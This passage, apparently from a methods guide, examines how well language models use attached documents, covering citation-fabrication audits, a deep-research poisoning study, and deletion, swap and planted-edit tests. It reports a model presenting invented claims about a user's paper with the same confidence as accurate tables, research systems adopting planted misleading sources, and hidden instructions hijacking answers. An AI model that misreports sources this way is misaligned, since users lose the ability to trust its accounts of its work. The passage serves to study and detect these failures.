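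The looser rule is probably more accurate. Another model searched the web for 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. Naser estimates that 58% of the "hallucinated" citations are probably real papers with faulty details, while only 6% don't resemble anything in the databases. If those 6% are the outright inventions, they would make up about 2.5% of all the citations.

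Every model did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when asked for recent references than when asked for foundational ones. This is consistent with models recalling references from memory, since training text mentions older, famous papers more often. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 under both matching rules.

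*GhostCite* (2026) found an even wider range across 13 models, from 14% to 95%. Allowing models to search online had no consistent effect on the rate.

Invented references also get into published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 do not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three language-processing conferences in which the share of papers with invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Authors and reviewers could have caught these references by looking up the titles.

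### Why a real citation is harder to catch

Searching for the title usually exposes an invented reference. It doesn't reveal that a real report fails to support the claim it is cited for, because the title and authors are right, the link opens, and the page is on the right topic. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes this pattern across 14 models. Their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the accuracy of the cited claims was the weakest of the three qualities measured. Accuracy fell further when the models searched more.

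To catch the error, the researcher has to find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the exact wording of the claim. She might quickly find a passage on audits and stop there, without noticing that it says "every two years" or applies only to the largest developers. The error can also be an exaggeration, as when models described earlier papers as covering more of a research idea than they did.

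A comparison at least doubles this work, since it needs a supporting passage from each document.

Asking several models is also less helpful here, because their agreement shows that a cited work probably exists, not that it supports the claim. In Naser's audit, only 16.5% of titles cited by a single model matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of titles cited by three or more.

### When the source itself misleads

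A report can also reach a false conclusion because its sources are wrong, even when they support its claims. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a model write documents supporting it. They added these documents to the material that two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, could retrieve, and ran each system with three different models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if the report endorsed it, not if it merely mentioned or rebutted it.

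No report adopted the false conclusion without a misleading document, but 54.7% did with one. Using more documents made little difference, with rates of 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five. The table shows how other conditions affected the rate.

| What varied | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| When the document became available | Before the research: 40.5%; during it: 44.2%; just before the final writing: 85.5% |
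| Style of the document | Research paper: 61.0%; blog: 53.0%; news article: 44.0%; social media post: 37.5% |
| Standing of the supposed institution | High: 61.0%; medium: 57.7%; low: 46.2% |

Timing had the largest effect, and the document's rank in the search results hardly mattered. A system that reads a false claim early may still find something that contradicts it, but a system that reads it just before writing has no such chance. The system may also be more likely to drop an early document before the final writing stage than one added at the end.

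The models could recognize these documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, including the three in the research systems, had all classified as misleading when asked to check them using web search. The same models still often adopted the documents' conclusions while doing research.

Two defenses helped, but not reliably. Without any defense, 60–76% of DeerFlow's reports adopted the false conclusion. An instruction to verify evidence reduced this to 37–57%, depending on the model. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20–58%. Using both defenses reduced it to 15–62%, but one model did worse with both than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same material as the original system, so it could find the misleading documents again and accept them.

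Google's commercial system, Gemini Deep Research, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one misleading document and 54% with three. The rate was only 8% when the misleading material came from low-standing institutions.

The results show that a single convincing source can be enough to make research go wrong, but these rates don't measure how often that happens in ordinary research. The test supplied a document written for the exact question, usually in the style of a paper from a respected institution. DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote the documents and judged the reports, and it was also one of the models tested.

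### Accurate tables beside invented claims

The September 2026 session in which Fable 5 mixed accurate tables with unsupported claims involved a user's own files instead of web sources. Luis Sánchez, the author of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, was using the model to help prepare that paper. The model made three claims about his study that it had not verified:

- It wrongly described one of his scripts as the program that generated the study's hardest questions.
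- It stated that the paper had no test requiring long chains of reasoning, although it did.
- It ranked the objections that a hostile reviewer might raise, based on an arrangement of the tested models that it had not checked.

The third claim shows how one unchecked assumption can support a whole analysis. A list of objections can look careful and useful even if part of the study it criticizes is imaginary. The same could happen if a model assumed the report had a two-year audit rule and then explained at length why the draft departs from it.

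When Sánchez confronted the model, it wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This admission is weak evidence of what happened, because a model's explanation of an earlier answer is newly generated text, and models may agree with a user who challenges them. Sánchez's check of the source documents is much stronger evidence that the claims were false.

A single case can show that correct figures from a recent model don't guarantee the explanations beside them, but not how common the problem is, whether other models share it, or what caused it. Sánchez was reporting on his own use of the model, and he selected the incident because something had gone wrong. The transcript is available to reviewers only on request.

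He also reports that the false claims sounded as confident as the accurate figures. His controlled test supports that point better than the incident does. Six models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, with the relevant files mixed in among others. When the models answered wrongly and gave a confidence rating, it was 80 or more out of 100 in 72% of cases. That share falls to about 50% under a provisional rescoring that accepts more answers as correct, but even then a reader could not identify many of the errors from the stated confidence.

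## Testing context use by removing or changing documents

A tester can check whether a comparison depended on the supplied documents by removing or changing them and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. This requires only ordinary access to the model.

The five tests in the table are prepared the same way. The tester collects pairs of documents, writes a question with a definite answer for each pair, and decides in advance how to score the replies. The tester sends each request in a new session with web search and saved memories turned off, so the model can't look up the missing text or repeat an earlier answer. Apart from the documents, every word of the request stays the same.

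| Test | What the model receives | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| No-context baseline | The question without any documents | Correct answers, compared with the number when the documents are attached |
| Removal of one document | Only one document of the pair | Verdicts that the model gives anyway, and replies that point out the gap |
| Document swap | A different document in place of one of the two | Verdicts that change to fit the new document |
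| Planted edit | The same pair with one fact changed | Verdicts that follow the change |
| Change of order | The same pair in reverse order | Verdicts that change although the documents didn't |

### The no-context baseline

The tester runs all the questions with the documents and then again without them. The no-context ratio is

R = accuracy without the documents / accuracy with the documents.

If a model answers 63% of the questions correctly without the documents and 84% with them, R is 63/84 = 0.75, and the documents add 21 points. R is near 0 when the model can answer hardly any of the questions without the documents, and near 1 when it does almost as well without them, in which case the questions barely test reading.

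The ratio measures how much the questions require the documents, not how the model reached each answer. When the documents are attached, the model may read an answer that it could also have recalled or guessed, so a ratio of 0.75 doesn't mean that three quarters of the correct answers came from memory.

Guessing also inflates the ratio. If each question has only two possible verdicts, a model that guesses gets about 50% right. The model in the example is 13 points above chance without the documents and 34 points above it with them, so the ratio of those margins is 13/34, or 0.38. Anyone who reports a no-context ratio should therefore also give both accuracies and the number of possible answers.

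The gain of 21 points is a net figure. In a test of 100 questions, the documents might have corrected 21 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, or corrected 37 and made 16 right answers wrong. In the second case, the documents often misled the model, but the tester can see this only by comparing the answers with and without the documents question by question.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the ratio varies. It reports scores for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on six sets of questions with and without the relevant passages. The scores are F1, which here measures how closely the words of a reply match those of the reference answer. The last column divides the first score by the second.

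| Question set | Without the passage | With the passage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 7.6 | 37.1 | 0.20 |
| SQuAD | 15.1 | 71.1 | 0.21 |
| MuSiQue | 6.5 | 24.5 | 0.27 |
| HotpotQA | 20.7 | 65.2 | 0.32 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 15.5 | 47.5 | 0.33 |
| ROPES | 35.6 | 57.1 | 0.62 |

A good score on ROPES is weaker evidence that the model read the passage than a good score on SQuAD. But the ratio also depends on the prompt. These scores come from a prompt that asked for only the answer. Without that instruction, the model wrote long replies that matched the short reference answers poorly, and it scored 1.8 on ROPES without the passage and 2.4 with it. The ratio was 0.75, as in the worked example, but the passage added only 0.6 points.

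*MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, reports an average accuracy of 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it, a ratio of 0.42. Without the document, the model could still answer questions about well-known public facts, such as the 2030 target date for malaria. It did much worse on details, answering "many" instead of two when asked how many obstacles a document described. Similarly, a model might know that a famous report favors outside audits without knowing the recommended interval between them.

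The tester also has to decide whether to tell the model that the documents are missing. GPT-5.1 did worse on image questions when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was gone and asked it to guess. It is therefore safer to run the baseline both with and without that notice, and to take the higher score as what the model can achieve without the documents.

Test designers also use the baseline to discard questions. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark about long case files, had three models try 1,604 questions without the files and dropped the 190 that at least two models answered correctly. This filter probably missed some guessable questions, because the models were told to abstain if they weren't confident. A different model might also remember answers that these three didn't, so a tester still needs to run the baseline on the model being tested.

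### Removing one of the two documents

A model can base its comparison on only one of the two documents, and the no-context baseline won't reveal this. The tester therefore runs each question with both documents, with only the first, and with only the second. When a document is missing, the tester counts how often the model points this out, how often it gives a verdict anyway, and how many of those verdicts are correct.

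Tests of this kind showed that a dataset used in earlier research did not always require models to combine documents. People wrote the questions in HotpotQA to require two Wikipedia paragraphs, and each question comes with those two paragraphs and eight others. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine them. It scored 67 F1, while the best systems at the time scored about 70.

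People also did nearly as well without one of the two paragraphs needed to answer a question. On 200 questions in which one of these paragraphs leads to the other, graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82 with one of the two withheld. One question asked for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs was about an animal, so a reader could answer "pygmy chimpanzee" without finding out what the reserve protects.

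Comparison questions were a better test of whether a model uses both paragraphs. Min and colleagues sorted them with a set of rules and judged that 45% required both, including "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" The single-paragraph model scored 54 on this group, close to chance for questions that mostly have two possible answers. It scored 71 on comparison questions that could be answered from one paragraph, such as which of two writers came from England.

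A real comparison question is hard to answer from only one of the two paragraphs, at least for a model with little memorized knowledge. A current model has probably memorized when Conan Doyle and Lively were born, so a question about their birth dates would not test whether it used either paragraph.

*MuSiQue* (2021) made questions harder to answer from partial reading by building them out of simpler ones, so that each step requires the answer to an earlier step. The policy researcher can use a simpler method, which is to choose values that don't make the answer obvious. If her draft required an audit every month, nearly any report would be laxer, and a model could answer correctly from the draft alone. Her interval of twelve months is better, since a report could easily recommend a longer or shorter one. She also needs about as many pairs in which the draft is laxer as pairs in which it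 is stricter. If the draft were stricter in most pairs, a model that always answered "stricter" would score well.

A model that gives a verdict when the report is missing may still use the report when it has it. In the image experiments, models often answered questions about scanned documents they hadn't been given, but they did far better when they had the documents.

### Swapping one document for another

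In a document swap, the tester replaces the report with another document that leads to a different verdict. Suppose the original report recommends an audit every two years, the replacement recommends one every six months, and the draft being compared falls in between. A model that uses the document it is given should call the draft stricter than the original report but laxer than the replacement.

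When a tester replaces the original report with another document, the right reply depends on what the replacement is called. If the replacement has the original's title and file name, the model should compare the draft with the new text. If the replacement keeps its own title, the model should point out that it isn't the report named in the request. The tester therefore needs to choose one version beforehand.

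In their swap test, Zhong and colleagues used unrelated passages taken from other, randomly chosen examples. Their model answered 17.1% of the questions correctly with these passages and 18.4% with no passage. It used content from the unrelated passage in 6.3% of answers. The unrelated text did little harm, but such text is easy to identify as irrelevant from its topic.

A related test uses harder, more realistic replacement documents. Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's eight extra paragraphs with ones that their model was likely to mistake for the answer, and its score fell from 67 to 47. Training on such paragraphs raised the score to 60, so the model could learn new shortcuts for handling them.

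The policy researcher could replace the report with a closely related document, such as last year's edition or another organization's report on audits. She should also try an unrelated text, such as a cookbook. If last year's edition has a different audit rule and the model still gives the same verdict with the current report, last year's edition and the cookbook, the verdict doesn't depend on the attachment. If the model declines to answer when given the cookbook but describes last year's rule as the current one, it checks the document's topic but not its edition.

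Swapping documents can also test influences other than facts. Zyskind, for example, replaced the closest earlier paper and measured the effect on how models described a new research idea.

A variation adds documents instead of replacing them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a test that takes factual questions the model can attempt from memory and adds documents that don't contain the answer. Ideally, accuracy should not fall. The developers created the test because training on too narrow a mix of document questions had made their model rely too heavily on any text it was given. A model with this fault could have an excellent no-context ratio and still be bad at choosing which documents to use.

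### Planting an edit

Swapping a document changes everything in it at once, so the tester can't tell which part the model used. The tester can instead plant an edit that changes one fact, knowing in advance how the answer should change.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed an automatic version of this test. Their program found the answer to a question in a passage and replaced it everywhere with another name, place, date or number. In one example, the edited passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If p_o is the share of answers that keep the original fact and p_s the share that follow the edit, their memorization ratio is

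M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

If 15% of answers keep the original and 60% follow the edit, M is 0.15/0.75 = 0.2. The remaining 25% fit neither version and don't affect the ratio, so a tester should report all three shares. In the 2021 experiments, the model trained on Google search questions rarely followed the edit more than half the time. But the 2021 models are long outdated. When Zhong and colleagues edited passages to contradict facts Qwen3-4B-Instruct had learned, the model followed the passage in 84.7% of cases and kept to the learned fact in 11.9%.

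The same method works for comparisons if the edit reverses the verdict. Suppose a tester has 50 pairs of studies, each pair measuring the effect of the same treatment, and asks which study reports the larger effect. She changes one study's result in each pair so that the other study now has the larger effect. The verdict reverses in 31 of the 50 pairs, or 62%. But models vary from run to run, so she also runs the unedited pairs a second time, and the verdict changes in 4, or 8%. The net effect of the edit is

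62 − 8 = 54 percentage points.

The result is good evidence that the edited figures influenced many of the verdicts. The verdict stayed the same in 19 pairs, but this doesn't show that the model ignored the documents in those pairs. The model may have read the edited figure and rejected it, or read both figures and compared them wrongly.

A tester who changes a study's main result has to change it everywhere it appears, which may include the abstract, a table and the conclusion. The tester also has to change anything that depends on the result, such as a margin of error or a claim that the effect is "twice as large as expected". If the tester changes only the abstract, the study contradicts itself and neither verdict is clearly right.

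The edit should also be plausible. Longpre and colleagues deliberately tried nonsensical edits, such as replacing Saint Peter with the United Nations at the gates of heaven. When an edit replaced a number or date with words, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training. A model that ignores a nonsensical edit might still follow a sensible one, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the document.

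Even ordinary substitutions can make the intended answer harder to identify. When Longpre and colleagues checked samples by hand, graders identified it in 82% of passages with ordinary substitutions and in 91% of the original passages, so a model can't fairly be expected to reach 100%. The tester can have someone answer the questions about the edited passages without seeing the intended answers, and drop any that this person gets wrong.

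### Two copies with different invented values

When a test compares an original document with an edited copy, the model may remember the original. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by picking one fact in a passage, such as a name or a date, and making two copies of the passage, each with a different invented value for that fact. They then asked the same question about each copy.

Without a passage, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was right 0.4% of the time, so it could almost never answer from memory or by guessing. With the passage, it gave the right value for 93.8% of copies and got both copies right in 88.6% of pairs. It gave the other copy's value in 0.2% of answers.

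In a comparison, the two invented values should lead to opposite verdicts. If the draft requires an audit every twelve months, one copy of the report could recommend an audit every nine months and the other every eighteen. The draft is then laxer than the first copy and stricter than the second. A model that always answers "stricter" is right for one copy in each pair, so its ordinary accuracy is 50%. If a pair counts only when both verdicts are right, that model scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

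Nine and eighteen months are believable values but unusual enough to be informative. Six months and two years would look more natural, but they are common enough that a model could produce them without using the documents. Seven and a half months would be hard to guess but might look like a mistake.

The test shows whether the model can use the text when it has no competing memory, but not how it would handle a famous report whose real interval it knows. Qwen3-4B-Instruct followed invented values about nine points more often than edits that contradicted known facts. The two tests used different questions, so the gap only roughly indicates how much memory matters. The policy researcher could make both kinds of edit to the same report, changing an invented detail in one test and the report's best-known recommendation in the other.

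### Repeated runs and uncertainty

One rerun gives only a rough idea of how much a model's verdicts vary. In Zyskind's study, just repeating a prompt changed how often the answers were hedged. It is better to run each version of each pair several times, perhaps five, and record the share of runs that give each verdict. A change from "first study" in all five runs to "second study" in all five is much stronger evidence than a drop in "first study" verdicts from three runs to two.

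Five runs on each of 50 pairs are not 250 independent tests, because the runs on one pair share the same documents and difficulties. The tester should average the runs within each pair before comparing the pairs.

The edited and unedited results also belong together, pair by pair. Let b be the number of pairs in which the verdict changed only after the edit, c the number in which it changed only in the unedited rerun, and n the total number of pairs. The net effect is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

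s = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In the worked example, b − c is always 31 − 4 = 27, but b and c depend on which pairs changed.

| Where the four unstable pairs were | b | c | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval for the net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All among the 31 that reversed after the edit | 27 | 0 | 7 points | 40 to 68 points |
| All among the 19 that did not | 31 | 4 | 9 points | 36 to 72 points |

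The effect is clearly above zero in both cases, but the test can't distinguish a model that follows 40% of edits from one that follows 65%. The tester would need about four times as many pairs to halve the width of the interval.

Rerunning the same request also underestimates how easily a model changes its verdict. Some software can make a model give nearly the same reply each time, even if a small change in wording would alter the verdict. A stricter comparison is to edit the document without changing its meaning, such as by replacing "every 24 months" with "every two years", which should never change the verdict. If these edits change 10% of verdicts and edits that alter the meaning change 62%, the net effect is 52 percentage points.

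Longpre and colleagues ran this kind of check by replacing a name with an equivalent, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". At least 15% of answers then matched neither name. In a sample of 40 of these answers, 40% were versions of the original name that the scoring program was too strict to recognize. A tester who scores replies automatically should read a sample of the failures before blaming the model.

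### Changing the order

To test the effect of order, the tester sends each pair twice, once with the draft first and once with the report first. The question should refer to the documents by title, because "the first document" would refer to a different document each time. The verdict should stay the same. If it changes more often than it does when the same prompt is rerun, this suggests that the order is affecting the model's comparison.

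A model that always calls the first document stricter would be right in one order and wrong in the other, for an accuracy of 50%. As with the two copies, the tester can count a pair as correct only if the model is right both times. Combining the two tests gives four requests per pair, one for each copy of the report in each order. A model that gets all four right has followed the invented value wherever it appeared.

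If a model gives the same verdict after the two documents are swapped, that alone is not evidence that it read them, because a model that ignores both and answers from memory won't be affected by their order. Swapping the documents can only reveal a weakness. In MisleadQA, for example, models were much more likely to adopt a false passage's answer when that passage came before the correct one.

In *CUB*, a benchmark of how models use supplied text, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) found little relationship between an answer's position in a passage and how well models used it. They note that their passages were fairly short and that earlier work found larger effects in long ones. A tester who plans to attach two long reports should therefore use long reports when testing whether order matters.

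Shuffling the parts of a single document is a different test, because their order may carry meaning. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tests models on questions about online discussions, where the order of comments can show who is replying to whom. Across 18 models, average accuracy was 43.9% on the full benchmark. On smaller sets of questions, it was 40.4% when the comments were shuffled and 38.0% when models were given only the question.

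The benchmark paper interprets the last figure as evidence that the question's wording is not enough to answer it. But if the sets are comparable, the no-context ratio is 0.87 and the discussions add only about six points. The benchmark would then measure the models' ability to follow a discussion less than their ability to answer without reading it.

### Documents that the model cannot remember

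A model can't have memorized a document published after its training. The policy researcher could therefore test the model on reports from the past few weeks, or on reports she has written herself. Zhong and colleagues took the second approach, writing short passages about invented people, organizations and places. Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered 1.3% of the questions correctly without the passages and 91.4% with them.

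Using new material doesn't prevent guessing. A model that was not trained on a new report may still guess correctly that it recommends yearly audits, because such reports usually do. A new edition may also repeat most of the previous one. Testers therefore still need the no-context baseline, even when they are sure of the dates.

Comparing scores on old and new material can show whether memorization inflates them. *LongSocialBench* includes Stack Exchange discussions from 2008–2018, which are likely to be in training data, and Hacker News discussions from early 2026. Six leading commercial models averaged 51.1% on the older discussions and 53.0% on the newer ones. If the models had relied on memorized discussions, they should have done better on the older ones. But the two websites differ in subject and style, so the newer questions may have been easier. *LongSocialBench* acknowledges that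 the test can't fully rule out memorization.

A stricter version would use the same questions for documents of the same kind from before and after the end of training, such as successive quarterly reports from the same agency.

### Checking that the documents allow an answer

Before running any of the tests, the tester should check that someone with only the supplied documents could answer the question. If the documents don't contain the answer, a small gain from supplying them doesn't show whether the model used them. Joren and colleagues introduced this idea as "sufficient context".

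Gemini 1.5 Pro made this check automatically. Given one worked example, it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Searching the text for the known answer agreed with the labels 81% of the time. Text search wouldn't work for most comparisons, because an answer such as "stricter" doesn't have to appear in either the draft or the report.

They tried a method that takes less compute, which splits the text into pieces of up to 1,600 tokens and judges the whole text sufficient if any one piece is. It would also fail on comparisons of two long documents. Usually no single piece contains both positions, so the method would judge the text insufficient even when the full text supports the comparison. The checker needs to be given the relevant passages from both documents together.

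The check matters because even well-known tests contain many questions that the supplied text doesn't settle. Joren and colleagues' automatic checker judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions they sampled. Suppose a search system returns passages from both documents for only 60 of 100 comparisons, and the documents raise the number of correct answers by 21. If all the improvement comes from those 60, the gain is 35 percentage points on them and zero on the other 40. The overall gain of 21 points would then understate how well the model uses passages from both documents when it gets them.

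The 2024 models that Joren and colleagues tested still made errors when the documents contained enough information to answer the question, so better searching would not have fixed those errors. When the models failed to answer correctly even with that information, they gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained.

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) proposes separating the problems by running the same questions in four conditions. The scores here are invented.

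| What the model receives | Correct |
|---|---|
| No evidence | 63% |
| The passages a search returned | 78% |
| Both documents in full | 84% |
| Only the passages needed for the answer | 93% |

With only the necessary passages, the model still gets 7% wrong, so it sometimes misreads or miscompares them. Accuracy falls another nine points when it has to find those passages in the full documents. It falls six more when the model is given search results instead, even though they contain less text, probably because the search sometimes misses a passage. The policy researcher could address the search errors by attaching the full documents, but this wouldn't fix the errors the model makes even with only the necessary passages.

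### Reading the results

A model may give the same verdict after a document is removed because it recalls the document's contents. If it recalls that the report recommends an audit every two years, for example, it will call the draft stricter than the report whether or not the report is attached. Removing the report therefore can't show whether the model read it, but editing the recommendation in the attached copy can, because the text then differs from what the model recalls.

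A verdict may change because the edit distracted the model, as in contextual entrainment, so the tester should predict the new verdict before running the test and count only changes to that verdict. If an edit shortens the report's interval from two years to nine months, the verdict should go from "stricter" to "laxer". A change to "about the same" would show that the edit affected the answer, but it wouldn't show that the model understood the edit.

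The model may also treat the edit as an error. If it reports nine months and adds that the published report recommends two years, it has used both the text and its memory. For many purposes this is the best possible answer, but a program that only checks for the word "laxer" might score it as a failure.

*CUB* gives some evidence that skepticism of this kind affects results. It tests 11 models with gold passages (which contain the right answer), conflicting passages (which contradict the model's memory) and irrelevant passages. Its CounterFact question set uses single sentences with one fact changed, such as Barack Obama's birthplace. The more strongly a model favored an answer before seeing any text, the less often it followed the changed sentence (correlation −0.44). Models trained to follow instructions also tended to follow these sentences less often than models without this training.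 Hagström and colleagues suggest that the training may make models more critical of unreliable information.

A false sentence on its own is unlikely to override what a model learned in training. The same claim might have more effect inside a full report with a title page and a consistent argument, so editing the real document is a better test than pasting in a one-line summary.

*CUB* also shows that success on simple edits may not carry over to more realistic documents. Hagström and colleagues tested seven methods meant to improve the use of context. With three of them, including better prompts and extra training, every model that wasn't already perfect on the conflicting CounterFact sentences became nearly perfect. The same three methods brought no comparable improvement on questions with real Wikipedia passages or on fact-checking with evidence from the web.

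On the benchmark, a model given a gold or conflicting passage scores 1 point if it gives the passage's answer and 0 otherwise. With an irrelevant passage, it scores 1 point if it gives the same answer as it did with no passage, even if that answer is wrong. The score for irrelevant passages therefore measures resistance to distraction, not accuracy.

No method did well on every kind of passage. On the Wikipedia questions, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and extra training used relevant passages correctly 74% of the time, but it kept its earlier answer only 46% of the time when the passage was irrelevant. A smaller Qwen model that checked its own answers in several steps scored 59% and 73% on the same two measures. A policy researcher who adds an instruction such as "rely only on the attached documents" should repeat both the planted-edit test and the swap with an unrelated text, because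 the instruction might improve one result and worsen the other.

Some of *CUB*'s figures are based on few cases. Only about 17 of its 4,302 fact-checking examples (0.4%) have irrelevant evidence, so a resistance score of 94% on them means 16 out of 17. The benchmark also gives models one document at a time, so it doesn't test whether a model can keep two documents apart, and it includes no reasoning models.

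A verdict alone often has several possible explanations, and asking for the two audit intervals as well helps narrow them down. In the table's example, the draft requires an audit every twelve months, and the tester has changed the interval from 24 months to nine everywhere it appears in the report.

| Reply | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The draft is laxer, at 12 months against 9 | The model used the edited text. |
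| The draft is stricter, at 12 months against 24 | The 24 is no longer in the file, so it came from memory or a guess. |
| The draft is stricter, at 12 months against 9 | The model found the right figures but compared them wrongly. |
| The attached copy has 9 months, but the published report has 24 | The model read the edit and noticed the conflict. |
| The draft is stricter, with no figures | The reply doesn't show whether the model used the report. |

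## Tracing a comparison back to the text behind it

Changing a fact in a report can show that the report affected a model's verdict, but it tests only that fact. Attribution starts from the finished comparison and looks for the passages that support each sentence or that caused the model to write it, which are often different passages.

### Support and cause

Suppose the policy researcher attaches both documents and the model writes "the draft is stricter on audits than the report". The draft requires an audit every twelve months and page 40 of the report recommends one every two years, so these passages support the claim with respect to frequency. But the model may have written the sentence because of the promise of "a light touch for young companies" in the report's preface. In that case, deleting the preface would make the model much less likely to write the sentence, even though deleting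 page 40 would leave it about as likely as before.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that cause a model to make it. The difference is most useful when a model has misread something. If the report asks companies to publish a summary every three years and the model mistakes this for the audit interval, a search for support finds nothing, but a search for causes leads to the misread passage. If the model wrote the sentence from what it learned in training, a search for causes should find no passage in the report.

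Most readers would accept a citation to page 40 even if the model had based its comparison on the preface. The citation would be plausible in the sense Sun (2026) uses in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, meaning that people find it coherent and understandable, but it would not be faithful.

### Deleting one passage at a time

The most direct way to find causes is to delete a passage and see how much less likely the model's response becomes. If C is the context, Q the question and R the response, the score of passage i is

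aᵢ = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without passage i, Q).

A program feeds the model its original response and reads off the probability of each word, so the model doesn't have to write anything new. To trace one statement, the program uses the probability of that statement given everything the model had written before it.

The table shows invented scores for the word "stricter", using natural logarithms.

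| Passage deleted | Probability of "stricter" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – |
| The draft's twelve-month rule | 15% | 1.39 |
| The report's preface | 20% | 1.10 |
| The report's two-year recommendation | 57% | 0.05 |
| The report's section on whistleblowers | 60% | 0 |

The comparison is right about frequency, but the model hardly used the passage that supports it. If the report had kept the same preface but recommended an audit every six months, the model would probably still have written "stricter".

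This method needs one run for every passage, plus one for the full context. If the two documents contain 1,000 sentences, tracing a single statement takes 1,001 runs. Testing every combination of sentences would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is why, as *SelfCite* (2025) explains, ContextCite uses an approximation. It works as follows:

1. Make a few dozen copies of the context, keeping or deleting each sentence at random.
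2. For each copy, compute the probability p of the original response and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds by adding up a weight for each sentence present. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.
4. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

A few dozen runs can be enough because a model often relies on only a small subset of its sources for a given piece of text, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also notes. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences with 32 runs.

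ContextCite tested its method on summaries and question answering with two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, the method matched or beat scores based on text similarity, on gradients and on attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each earlier word. Attention did nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi. In another test, instructions hidden in the context hijacked the model's answer. The method ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, which is good evidence that it finds the cause when there is a single strong one.

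A later method, *SelfCite*, uses the effect of deleting text to train models to cite better. Other methods try to reduce the computation that deletion requires by reusing stored results, scoring whole sections before sentences, or substituting a smaller model for the large one. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) write in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that such shortcuts are fast but offer no guarantee of accuracy.

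Their own method comes with a proof. It estimates the effect of deleting each token, for all tokens at once, and the number of runs depends on the permitted error ε and not on the length of the prompt. It is proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε,

so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many runs, however long the report is. The proof assumes "stability", which roughly means that the joint effects of many tokens have to be small. Liaw and colleagues found signs of this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and report accurate estimates there. Whether the assumption holds for large models reading long reports is still open.

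All of these methods need the probabilities a model assigns to words, but chat products generally show only text. The policy researcher can do a rough version by hand, by running the prompt several times with and without the report's two-year recommendation and comparing the answers.

### Repeated facts and facts that work together

Deleting one passage at a time fails when a document gives the same information twice. If the report states its two-year interval in both the summary and chapter 4, the model can still use one when the other is deleted. Both passages then score zero, and the model appears to have ignored the interval.

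Comparisons also have the opposite problem, because a comparison needs a passage from each document. The table shows an invented example of each situation, with the probability the model gives to "stricter" when different passages are left in.

| Passages left in | Two copies of the same fact | One fact from each document |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 60% |
| Only one | 60% | 12% |
| Neither | 12% | 12% |
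| Score from deleting one passage | 0 | 2.4 |
| Weight in a fitted formula | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The scores in the last two rows are in log-odds, where falling from 60% to 12% is a drop of 2.4. Deleting one copy at a time gives each copy a score of 0, even though the model depends on having at least one. A formula like ContextCite's, fitted to all the combinations without the penalty, gives each passage 1.2 in both columns. This correctly shows that the repeated fact matters, but the score is the same whether either passage is enough or the model needs both. Shapley values, another common method, average a passage's effect over different sets of other passages and also give 1.2 in both columns.

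Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that adding up separate effects often predicted a model's behavior well, so this weakness may not matter much for ordinary questions. It should matter more for comparisons, where the model has to combine the two halves. Sun describes methods that capture such connections by scoring pairs of words or longer spans, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence.

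A simpler remedy is to delete every statement of the same fact together. If removing both copies changes the verdict but removing either one alone doesn't, they are redundant. Liaw and colleagues' method can also estimate the effect of deleting groups of tokens, but someone has to form the groups first, and a search for "two years" would miss a sentence that recommends "biennial" audits.

### Asking the model what it used

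Asking the model whether it used the report would be much easier. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a small-scale version of this question. They removed one word at a time from the text a model was working with, found the words whose removal changed what it wrote next, and asked the same model whether removing them would make a difference.

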